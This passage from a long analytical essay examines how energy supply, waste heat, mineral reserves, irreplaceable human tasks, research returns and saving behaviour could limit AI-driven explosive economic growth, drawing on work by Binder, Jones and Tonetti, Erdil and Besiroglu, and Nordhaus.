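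Flies and rats are also poor models for an economy's energy supply because they eat food that other organisms have already made. Their doubling times leave out the months it took to grow the grain they eat. A robot factory with unlimited electricity from outside would have the same advantage. Algae and duckweed, a tiny floating plant, are fairer comparisons because they live on sunlight. The fastest algae double in a couple of hours, and duckweed can double in two or three days. But they grow in water that brings dissolved nutrients to them, and they produce only more of themselves. Binder notes that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large rigid structure together or send energy over long distances, all of which industry needs.

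Very small machines might double in number as quickly as algae and still do what factories do. Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on a very small scale, to be the last and fastest stage of industrial growth. Small objects have more surface area for their volume, so they can take in materials faster.

Binder replies that nanotechnology wouldn't avoid the main constraints in his design. Batteries would still depend on the strength of chemical bonds, and power lines would still need metal to carry current. But he can't rule out an energy supply that doubles in several days if tiny machines could do everything locally, without moving or storing much energy.

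### Robots and chips may take longer

These calculations concern how fast the energy supply could double, and the rest of the economy might grow more slowly. In Binder's tables, making energy free raises the fastest growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, or a doubling every five and a half months. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limit growth. For the whole economy to double every 16 days, those industries would also have to become more than ten times as fast.

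Binder doesn't expect mining or smelting to be much of an obstacle. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. Forethought's note has a similar caveat, that growth could stall on any kind of factory or machine whose costs fall more slowly than those of robots.

This could be a serious problem for chip production, for example. If a batch of silicon wafers took three months to process, an economy that doubled every 16 days would be about 50 times as large by the time the chips were finished. Chip factories would need to start batches big enough for that larger economy.

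Binder had a smaller version of this problem with his power converters. Designers today would choose silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an economy expanding this fast. He used ordinary silicon instead, and accepted a magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy. Engineers might find similar substitutes for the parts of robots and computers that take longest to make, but Binder hasn't yet analyzed those machines in as much detail as the power grid.

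## How many doublings minerals, land and heat allow

If a power system doubled every 16 days, as Binder's design might, it would grow a millionfold in under eleven months. Earth has nowhere near enough land or metal for that. Steady doubling exhausts even a huge stock quickly, because each doubling uses about as much as all the earlier ones put together. Finding a second deposit as large as the first allows only one more doubling.

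Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, work out how long a fixed stock lasts. If yearly use starts at D and grows at a continuous rate g, a stock R lasts

t = ln(1 + gR/D)/g years.

By one estimate, the coal, oil, gas and uranium in the ground hold enough energy to last about a thousand years at the world's current rate of use. They would last nine and a half years if use doubled every year, and 13 months if it doubled every month.

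### From today's energy use to the Sun's whole output

Only a limited amount of sunlight arrives each second, although the supply doesn't run out in this way. The table shows how many doublings would take energy use from today's level, about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), to each of three ceilings.

| Ceiling | Power, TW | Doublings from today | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2.6 years |
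|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 | 8.2 | 8 months | 8 years | 22 years |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 173,000 | 13.1 | 13 months | 13 years | 35 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 44.1 | 3 years 8 months | 44 years | 117 years |

The count of doublings starts from 20 TW, or 633 exajoules a year, Nachtrieb and Smith's figure for world energy use. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a 2022 figure that works out slightly higher, and Binder uses 18 TW. Starting from 18 TW would add only about a seventh of a doubling.

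The first ceiling is the least certain. It assumes that Binder's panels, averaging 40 watts per square metre, cover all 149 million square kilometres of land, including farms, forests, cities and Antarctica. Panels on a tenth of the land would supply 600 TW, enough for just under five doublings. But switching from fuel to electricity would reduce the energy needed for the same work, which might add about one doubling.

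In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, and that collectors in space could supply a billion times more than that. That makes 41 doublings, close to the 44 in the table. The two estimates of the final ceiling differ more than sixfold, but that is less than three doublings.

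Erdil and Besiroglu consider it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth this century, because the economy is so far from them. They are right that these limits wouldn't stop such growth from starting. But if energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach the land ceiling in 22 years, so physical limits could still stop the growth well before the century ends.

Some activities could keep growing after energy use reaches its ceiling, because they could become far more efficient. Davidson and colleagues estimate that computer chips could do about three million times as many operations per joule before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. That would allow about 21 doublings of computing with no extra energy. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than twice the thermodynamic minimum, so efficiency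 gains could double their output once at most.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The planet then warms until it radiates the extra heat into space. Since a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, Balbi and Lingam's model gives a warming of

ΔT = T₀[(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1],

where T₀ is the original temperature (288 K, or 15 °C), F is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre, and Q is the extra heat. At first, each extra watt per square metre warms the planet by about 0.3 °C.

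Waste heat from world energy use now adds only 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the Earth by about 0.01 °C. The greenhouse gases that people have emitted add 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Waste heat would matter only after energy use had doubled many times, but switching to carbon-free nuclear power wouldn't remove it.

The next table applies the formula to energy from nuclear or fossil fuel. The first three thresholds come from studies that Balbi and Lingam cite.

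| Warming | Likely effect | Energy use, TW | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | If rapid, possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 10,000 | 9.0 |
| 12 °C | Heat makes large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals | 22,000 | 10.1 |
| 42 °C | Earth may start losing its oceans to space | 88,000 | 12.1 |
| 85 °C | The average surface temperature reaches 100 °C | 220,000 | 13.4 |

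The formula probably understates the warming. Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of the heat that industry in the United States and western Europe might release by 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula also leaves out further changes in the atmosphere, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds.

The table shows the temperatures at which the planet would eventually settle. Oceans take years to warm, so an economy that doubled every month could pass a dangerous level of energy use before much of the warming had occurred.

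Nachtrieb and Smith calculate only the boiling point, which they call the Kelvin limit. They put it 14.4 doublings away, or 67 years at a continuous growth rate of 15% a year. Their model has no greenhouse effect, so its Earth starts at −18 °C instead of 15 °C. Correcting this brings the limit one doubling closer. They also assume that all energy use will grow as fast as AI's electricity use has grown recently, although AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If only AI's electricity use grew that fast, the limit would be decades further away.

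A blog post, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), correctly objects that Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface boiled. But moving the limit from boiling to 12 °C of warming removes only a little over three doublings.

Solar power adds less heat than nuclear or fossil power because most of the sunlight a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes only from light that would otherwise have been reflected into space. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, with perfectly efficient panels that reflect nothing, this is 30% of the energy produced, since Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight.

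Real panels have less of an advantage. At a sunny site, about 200 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, and Binder's film turns 40 of those watts into electricity. If the bare ground had reflected 30% of the light, a black panel would add 60 watts of heat. A nuclear plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity would add 120 watts for the same output. Covering all the land with panels like this would warm the planet by roughly 5 °C. So on Earth, land and heat set similar limits, at about eight to ten doublings.

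More fuel wouldn't raise the limit set by heat. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that seawater's deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel, holds over 20 million times as much energy as all the fossil fuel and uranium. If energy use doubled every year, that would be enough for 34 doublings, but the heat would make much of Earth uninhabitable after about ten. Balbi and Lingam mention that people could reflect more sunlight with particles in the air or shades in space, which would allow more waste heat. Reflecting sunlight would also leave less light for solar panels.

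### Metals become expensive before they run out

Mining companies use the richest deposits first. The average copper ore held about 2% copper in 1900 and holds about 0.5% today. Halving the grade means digging up and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, with about twice as much equipment.

Nearly all the copper people have ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in buildings and machines. An economy with twice as much of everything would therefore need roughly another 800 million tonnes. Binder used data on the size and grade of known deposits to estimate how low a grade of ore companies would have to mine to supply it.

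| Size of economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

These costs would barely slow an industrial boom at first. Metal mining accounts for a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, and Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, poorer ores would lower the growth rate of 0.79 per year by only about 0.02.

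The last row is less reliable. A tenfold economy would need about 7 billion tonnes of new copper, but estimates of all the copper left in mineable deposits, including undiscovered ones, are 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Mining that much would also bring ore grades close to the point where costs may jump. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals mostly occur in two forms. In ore, they form separate mineral grains that machines can sort from crushed rock. In ordinary rock, single atoms of metal sit inside the crystals of common minerals, and extracting them means breaking down the rock chemically. For copper, the shift from the first form to the second probably comes at a grade of about 0.1%, below which the energy needed per tonne may rise 100 to 1,000 times.

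Manufacturers would switch to other materials long before paying that much. Most electrical uses of copper would move to aluminium, whose main cost is the electricity for smelting. Aluminium makes up about 8% of Earth's crust, and Skinner's barrier doesn't apply to metals that common. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 30% larger and heavier.

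Some substitutes are much worse. Strong magnets made for high temperatures contain dysprosium, a rare metal that comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Ordinary ferrite magnets contain none, but they store only a tenth as much magnetic energy. That could matter for robots, which need many small, powerful motors.

Binder's lightweight solar system would also run short of some elements. The following table shows how much power it could supply before it used up known reserves of these elements, if nothing else used them. Reserves are the deposits that companies can mine profitably today.

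| Element | Known reserves, million tonnes | Power at which reserves run out, TW | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.19 at most | 60 | 1.6 |
| Iodine | 6.3 | 70 | 1.8 |
| Tin | 6.0 | 490 | 4.6 |
| Nickel | 140 | 540 | 4.8 |
| Copper | 980 | 1,100 | 5.8 |
| Iron | 87,000 | 3,200 | 7.3 |

Caesium and iodine go into the cells' light-absorbing layer. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to replace, but Binder thinks engineers could design cells without it. Most of the nickel goes into the batteries. Nodules on the floor of one part of the Pacific contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, nearly twice the reserves on land.

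Binder expects copper to become a constraint only once panels cover most of the land, but that estimate relies on deposits nobody has found yet. The copper already identified, including ore too poor to mine profitably today, would run out before panels covered half the land. Since the equipment is meant to last only a year, its makers would have to recycle nearly all the metal to keep the system running after it stopped growing.

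One reader of Binder's essays objected that, by a rough estimate, extracting gold and silver from common rock at the world's current rate of production would cost more than the entire economy. That is plausible, because both metals are scarce enough for Skinner's barrier to apply, but it would happen only after all the ore is gone. Most gold goes into jewellery, bars and coins, and people already own decades' worth of mine production, which electronics makers could buy if the price rose far enough. Binder's solar film contains neither metal. The objection is strongest for electronic parts that need gold and have no good alternative, though the amount per part could fall.

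### Oil, gas and coal

Unlike metal, fuel cannot be reused once it is burned. The world has extracted nearly 1,600 billion barrels of oil and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that roughly a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and machines that now exist. An economy four times as large would need three more sets of these, which would take about 1,500 billion barrels, all the recoverable oil left. With present methods, oil therefore allows two doublings at most, even before counting the fuel that cars, aircraft and ships would burn.

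Gas would last longer, because people have used only about 16% of it. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would bring that to 88%. Coal could support many doublings, and factories can turn it into liquid fuel, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. To double more than two or three times, an economy would have to replace most of its fossil fuel. In Binder's model, the replacements slow growth but don't stop it.

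### Leaving Earth

Collectors in space could raise the ceiling by another 31 doublings, from all the sunlight that reaches Earth to all the light the Sun emits. Nachtrieb and Smith describe the usual proposal, a Dyson swarm, in which vast numbers of separate collectors orbit the Sun. Factories and computers in space would radiate their heat there, but energy beamed to Earth would warm the planet just as nuclear power would, so most of these doublings would have to happen away from Earth.

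Companies have begun to plan for this on a tiny scale. SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of AI data centres and cited the eventual use of the Sun's whole output as a reason.

At one doubling a year, the 31 doublings gained by leaving Earth would delay the end of growth by only 31 years. Travel times would probably rule out monthly doubling. If materials took six months to arrive, an economy that doubled every month would be 64 times as large by the time they arrived.

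Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits growth. Sandberg points out that the volume of space people could reach in t years grows at most in proportion to t³. A volume growing that way has a continuous growth rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. Growth at any constant rate eventually outpaces this, so if resources grow with the volume people can reach, their growth must slow below exponential.

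Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the distance at which the speed of light limits growth in energy use. If a civilization has settled a sphere of radius X and its energy use grows at rate g, the edge of the sphere must expand at gX/3, which reaches the speed of light when X is 3/g light-years. With a doubling every year, X is 4.3 light-years, about the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun. At 30% a year it is 11 light-years, and a sphere of that radius contains only a handful of stars. Other stars would therefore allow almost no extra doublings if energy use doubled every year, and about five if it grew 30% a year. The Sun's output is close to a final limit on energy use for any economy that grows fast enough to count as a singularity.

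### Atoms, and growth in value alone

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* sets a much looser limit by counting the atoms in the galaxy. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. The same limit would allow at most about 250 years of yearly doubling, or 20 years of monthly doubling.

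Even these maximums are slightly too high, because an economy growing that fast would not have time to get to most of the galaxy. Light could reach roughly 100,000 stars in 200 years. If every atom in those stars and their planets supported an economy the size of today's, yearly doubling could last at most a little over 200 years. Monthly doubling could last about 16 years.

*Limits to growth* (Hanson, 2009) considers a world economy that doubles every 15 years for ten thousand years. It would grow by a factor of 10^200. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, quotes Hanson's result that each atom within a million light-years would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

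Bryan Caplan replied at Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." He expects working virtual reality within a century. After that, he sees no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't continue forever inside simulations, where everyone could rule a private universe. He doubts that scarce computing power would prevent this, because a simulation needn't get every atom right. Sandberg also thinks that growth in knowledge, culture or pure value may not face such strict limits. The physical limit on the information that a kilogram of matter one metre across can hold is high, at about 10^43 bits.

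Hanson doubts that virtual pleasures could be worth so much more than present life. Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* illustrates this doubt with a gamble. If one experience were worth 10^71 times the world's yearly output, a person who cared only about average results should accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. Karnofsky grants that something so valuable could exist, but he thinks anyone who understood value well enough to create it would probably reach the best possible arrangement of matter quickly, instead of improving it by 2% a year for thousands of years.

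The gamble is a poor test because output can rise a lot without happiness rising as much. Output per person in the United States is about 50 times what it was in the Roman Empire, but few Americans would accept a 50 in 51 chance of death to avoid living in the empire.

Karnofsky's stronger argument is that steady growth of a few percent a year is only a couple of centuries old, which gives little reason to expect ten thousand more years of it. Growing output a millionfold with flat energy use would also be difficult economically, because energy would have to become a negligible share of spending. A few rich buyers could then afford the entire supply, and since everyone else needs energy too, its price would rise until that share was no longer negligible.

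Physical limits alone don't rule out growth in value, but such growth doesn't raise the ceilings on energy use, steel or robots. It matters for definitions based on GDP, mostly after energy use has levelled off.

### How long a definition can require growth to last

These counts are another reason to state a minimum duration in doublings instead of years. If a definition required energy use to grow at or above a threshold rate for two years, an economy whose energy use doubled every month would have to expand beyond Earth to qualify, because 24 doublings are far more than the planet allows. Five years of monthly doubling would take more energy than the Sun emits. A slower economy whose energy use doubled every year could easily qualify, because it would need only two doublings.

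Three doublings, the minimum, would raise world energy use to 160 TW, more than oil could support but a small fraction of what solar panels could supply. Ten doublings would raise it to about 20,000 TW, over three times what panels on all the land could produce. Generating that much energy in reactors would warm the planet by nearly 12 °C.

A minimum of ten doublings would therefore suit some quantities much better than others. Computing could double ten times on Earth through better chips alone, and GDP might do so if value grew faster than energy use. Energy use could double ten times only if people covered much of the ocean with solar panels, accepted a far hotter planet or moved industry into space.

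## Scarce tasks, ideas and savings as economic limits

An economy with enough energy and metal for eight doublings could still stall after two if something else it needed stayed scarce. Many economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth expect that to be human work. They argue that machines will be unable to do some tasks for a long time, and that production can't do without those tasks. If both are true, the scarce tasks will eventually limit how fast the whole economy grows, however fast the machines multiply.

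Economists call such tasks weak links. Michael Kremer, who also built the population model described earlier, developed the idea partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that cold weather made the shuttle's rubber seals brittle, and the shuttle was lost even though many other parts worked.

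### How much one scarce group of tasks can hold back

How much damage a weak link does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one thing with another. At an elasticity of 0.5, if one kind of work becomes 10% more expensive relative to another, producers reduce their relative use of it by about 5%.

Suppose machines take over tasks that account for 95% of spending, people keep the other 5%, and the elasticity is 0.5. Let X be the amount of work done on the automated tasks and Z the amount done on the human ones, both equal to 1 at the start. Output is then

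Y = 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05/Z).

As machine work grows without limit, 0.95/X approaches zero and Y approaches 1/0.05, or 20. So output can rise at most 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, while human work stays fixed. The table shows how output grows if machine work doubles every year.

| Year | Machine work | Output | Growth in the past year | Share of spending on human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | 5% |
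| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 3 | 8 | 5.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | 16 | 9.1 | 54% | 46% |
| 5 | 32 | 12.5 | 37% | 63% |
| 6 | 64 | 15.4 | 23% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19.6 | 2% | 98% |

Growth stays above 30% for five years, during which output doubles more than three times. This would satisfy a definition that required 30% growth for three doublings, even though 5% of the tasks never get any easier. So a weak link like this one mostly limits the number of doublings. It would also slow the early doublings if people had to do some of the work of making machines, because machine work then couldn't keep doubling every year.

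This example assumes that nobody changes jobs after machines take over 95% of the work. If all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, Z would rise 20-fold. The ceiling would then be 400-fold growth, or 8.6 doublings. If the remaining tasks needed unusual skills that only one displaced worker in ten had, the ceiling would be 58-fold.

The elasticity matters even more. If people keep a share f of the tasks and the elasticity is σ, the ceiling is (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay in their current tasks and (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) when they all move into the tasks people keep. The next table holds f at 5%.

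| Elasticity | Ceiling if workers stay | Ceiling if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1-fold (1.1 doublings) | 42-fold (5.4) |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold (1.9) | 72-fold (6.2) |
| 0.5 | 20-fold (4.3) | 400-fold (8.6) |
| 0.7 | about 1,100-fold (10.1) | about 22,000-fold (14.4) |
| 1 or more | None | None |

At an elasticity of 1 or more the ceiling disappears, because producers can go on replacing scarce human work with plentiful machine work indefinitely.

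Economists disagree about the right number. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3, the average from one review of studies measuring substitution between capital and labour. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from another review. If no workers move, that range puts the ceiling anywhere from 12-fold to about 500 million-fold.

Jones and Tonetti have a good argument for the low end. When wages rise, companies give some tasks to machines, and the usual estimates count that switch as substitution, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves must be lower than those estimates. They also point out that computers have become enormously cheaper, yet their share of business income in the United States has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. With an elasticity above 1, that share should have risen. But all these estimates come from ordinary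 price changes, and nobody has observed how producers behave when one kind of work becomes a thousand times more plentiful than another.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, even extensive automation raises output little when most tasks are not automated. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does half of all paid work, including every task a remote worker could do, in unlimited quantities. That work accounts for about a third of GDP, and output rises by only 19%. Spread over ten years, this would add less than two percentage points to annual growth. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than 1%.

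### How quickly weak links disappear

A ceiling matters less if machines keep taking over the tasks that cause it. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly this has happened by having ChatGPT list essential tasks in several American industries and judge how far each was automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

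They then estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. These improvements raised productivity mainly because businesses kept automating new tasks. If businesses had stopped doing so in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the old tasks, the country would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If automation was actually half as fast as assumed, the machines' estimated advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

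For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, so that automation produces ideas, which produce more automation. They assume that people improve at their own tasks by 0.5% a year, that population grows by 1% a year and that the economy invests 20% of its output. In one version, machines improve at the pace of private business as a whole, and in the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

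| | Pace of private business | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Result if machines eventually do everything | Explosive growth, but not this century | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |

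In a later run of the model, from Jones's slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth in the fast version reaches 13% by 2040. That version starts in 2020 with about twice the normal American growth rate, so its dates are too early if the break from past trends has yet to happen.

If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth in both versions eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slow version, though, the next 75 years look the same as they would under full automation.

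The slow version also has a middle case, in which human tasks dwindle but never disappear. Its long-run growth rate is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly output feeds back into further output. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of 0.95 for Φ gives 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. If Φ were 0.97, the rate would be 32%. That difference in Φ is well within the uncertainty of the inputs, so the model supports a slow start much better than it supports any particular long-run rate.

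Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of the model but predicts that robots will match human workers by about 2030 and that growth will be at least 30% by 2040. It mainly argues that the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering once the remaining weak links are things like energy rather than human labour. That is correct, and Jones and Tonetti's own full-automation case works the same way. The disagreement is about how soon robots will be good enough, which a century of data on single-purpose machines can't settle.

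Which tasks stay human also matters. As examples, Jones and Tonetti suggest comforting a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Steel mills could multiply without nurses or footballers, but hardly without electricians. If only care and entertainment stayed human, GDP growth might slow as spending shifted towards them, while industry kept doubling. Industry itself would slow down if electrical work stayed human.

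### Nordhaus's tests of an approaching singularity

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, revised 2021) looked for signs of the opposite situation, in which machines replace people so easily that growth takes off. In his main simulation, as described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (computers, software and similar equipment) is 1.25, and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital gradually earns a larger share of income, and growth accelerates even though technology improves at a constant pace.

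A model like this predicts trends that should be visible well before growth becomes extreme. The table lists five, with results for the United States. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* explains most of them plainly.

| Measure | Expected before a singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Accelerating | Slowing |
| Price of investment goods relative to wages | Falling faster and faster | No acceleration |
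| Capital relative to output | Rising quickly | Not rising quickly |
| Capital's share of national income | Rising towards 100% | Rising modestly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising |

Only the last two tests pass. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* says Nordhaus concluded that there will be no singularity before 2100, and a comment under the post adds that the two tests that passed put it more than a century away.

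Newer figures are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, a pace that would take it to 100% around 2170, but computers' share of income fell. Income share isn't quite what Nordhaus measured, since a kind of capital can become more common and still earn less, but the fall is a bad sign for his model. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are also a bad sign, since they are mostly below 1. Much of this evidence stops at or before 2023, too early to show the effects of the recent boom in AI spending.

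The tests are better at showing whether a takeoff has started than at predicting when one will start. In Jones and Tonetti's slow version, for example, growth looks the same for 75 years on the path to full automation and on the path that stalls. Statistics about past decades would give even less warning of a sudden advance in robotics. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows indicators based on Nordhaus's, treats positive results as consistent with a coming explosion but not as proof of one.

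### Nine objections and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine reasons why AI that could replace most workers might still not cause explosive growth. They rated each in words, and each rating stands for a range of probabilities.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation slows AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs can't expand fast enough | 10–33% |
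| Automation of the hardest tasks is slow | 10–33% |
| AI is too hard to control or rely on | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits get in the way | 1–10% |

Each of the nine objections poses only a small risk to explosive growth, but the risks add up. If they were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate, about even odds, is near the top of that range because they think the objections tend to be correlated. If large numbers of capable AI workers turn out to be good at solving problems, they will probably overcome several of these obstacles.

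One rough estimate of whether scarce inputs will limit growth starts from history. Since the start of farming, growth has sped up about 30-fold and has met one major new bottleneck, slow population growth. Applying a statistical rule for rare events to this record gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. The final estimate is lower because land and energy use could both expand about a hundredfold or more.

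Slow automation would limit growth rates by spreading the gains over more years. If AI made the economy 10,000 times as large over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition could plausibly last 30 to 40 years at most. They think AI that can do everything could plausibly need up to ten billion times as much training computation as AI that noticeably affects the economy, and they expect better chips, better software and more spending to close that gap within that time. They add that even a steady pace of automation would produce slow growth first and very fast growth later if tasks are hard to substitute, because automating the last few tasks removes the remaining bottlenecks.

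AI that people couldn't trust to work unsupervised would have much the same effect as AI that couldn't do the work, because people would have to stay involved. Erdil and Besiroglu test a case in which people keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity is one-third. Output still rises eightfold if workers move to the remaining tasks. They say growth would be explosive if this rise took less than a decade, but it would average 30% a year only if the rise took less than eight years. If workers didn't move and the elasticity were 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti, output wouldn't double.

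A preference for human service is a weak link that technical progress cannot remove. Computers play better chess than any person, but people still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu think customers might insist on people for 5–10% of today's tasks. They use an elasticity of 0.7, which allows more than thousandfold growth. They also note that factories, weapons and energy use could multiply even if such preferences limited GDP growth.

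The historical objection is that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers came into use. Jones thinks those inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do no more than that. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of those inventions let an economy produce more workers by investing. This is a good reply if AI can do nearly everything, but if AI leaves many essential tasks to people, the historical record is a better guide than they allow.

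### What better ideas would add

A fully automated economy could keep doubling at a constant rate without new ideas, by copying its existing mines, factories and robots. The von Neumann growth rate measures how fast it could do this. But for each doubling to take less time than the one before, production methods have to keep improving, which requires research.

New ideas have been getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for returns to research in the American economy. At that value, as research effort keeps doubling, each doubling comes with a productivity gain of about 25% (2^0.32 is about 1.25), so productivity doubles only after research effort has grown nearly ninefold.

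That modest return could still shorten doubling times considerably, because an automated economy could expand research as fast as everything else. Suppose output initially takes a year to double, research is a fixed share of output, and improvements arrive without delay.

| Returns to research | Time for ten doublings | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.16 | 6.4 years | 4 months |
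| 0.32 | 4.5 years | 40 days |

Real discoveries take time to make and put into use, so these figures are too optimistic for research done by any known method. But they show that diminishing returns to research needn't stop acceleration, and that even with no returns at all, a one-year doubling time would stay at one year.

New ideas may also have to make up for inputs that can't expand, such as land. Let d measure how output responds when the economy doubles every input it can. If output doubles too, d is 1; if output rises by only 60%, d is 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates when d plus the returns to research is above 1. With returns of 0.32, d has to be above 0.68 for growth to accelerate, and they think it is well above that. If d were below 0.68, growth would slow with each doubling even though research continued.

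Jones and Tonetti assume almost the same returns to research, one-third, but they take the number from the same study, so their agreement adds no evidence. That study measured research by people. Cheap AI researchers might raise the returns, but they might also use up the easier discoveries sooner.

To be conservative, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate growth without technological progress. They estimate that the computing hardware to replace one worker costs about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country, could grow by 30% a year. If the hardware cost ten times as much, which is plausible, the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow that fast.

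### How much people would save

The von Neumann growth rate assumes that nobody consumes anything. Economists have a standard formula for how fast an economy grows when people balance present consumption against future consumption:

g = (maximum rate − impatience) / aversion to uneven consumption.

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it comes later. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. At a value of 1, someone with twice the income gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar; at 2, a quarter as much. People who expect to be far richer in a few years have little reason to spend less now. They save until the return on saving compensates for both their impatience and their growing wealth, which gives the formula.

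Binder applied it to his maximum rates of 0.59 and 0.95 per year, which already include depletion and construction lags. He got growth of 0.32 and 0.57 per year, or doubling times of 2.2 and 1.2 years. These results correspond to impatience of about 0.1 per year and an aversion of about 1.5. Most estimates of aversion are between 1 and 2, so the table shows that range.

| Aversion to uneven consumption | Maximum rate 0.59 | Maximum rate 0.95 |
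|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 (17 months) | 0.85 (10 months) |
| 1.5 | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |
| 2 | 0.25 (2.8 years) | 0.43 (1.6 years) |

Ordinary preferences could keep growth just below the explosive threshold, at about 28% a year in the slowest case. Fear of a catastrophe could slow it further. If people saw a 20% chance each year of losing their savings to one, their impatience would rise to about 0.3. Growth would then fall to about 21% a year, assuming an aversion of 1.5 and the lower maximum rate.

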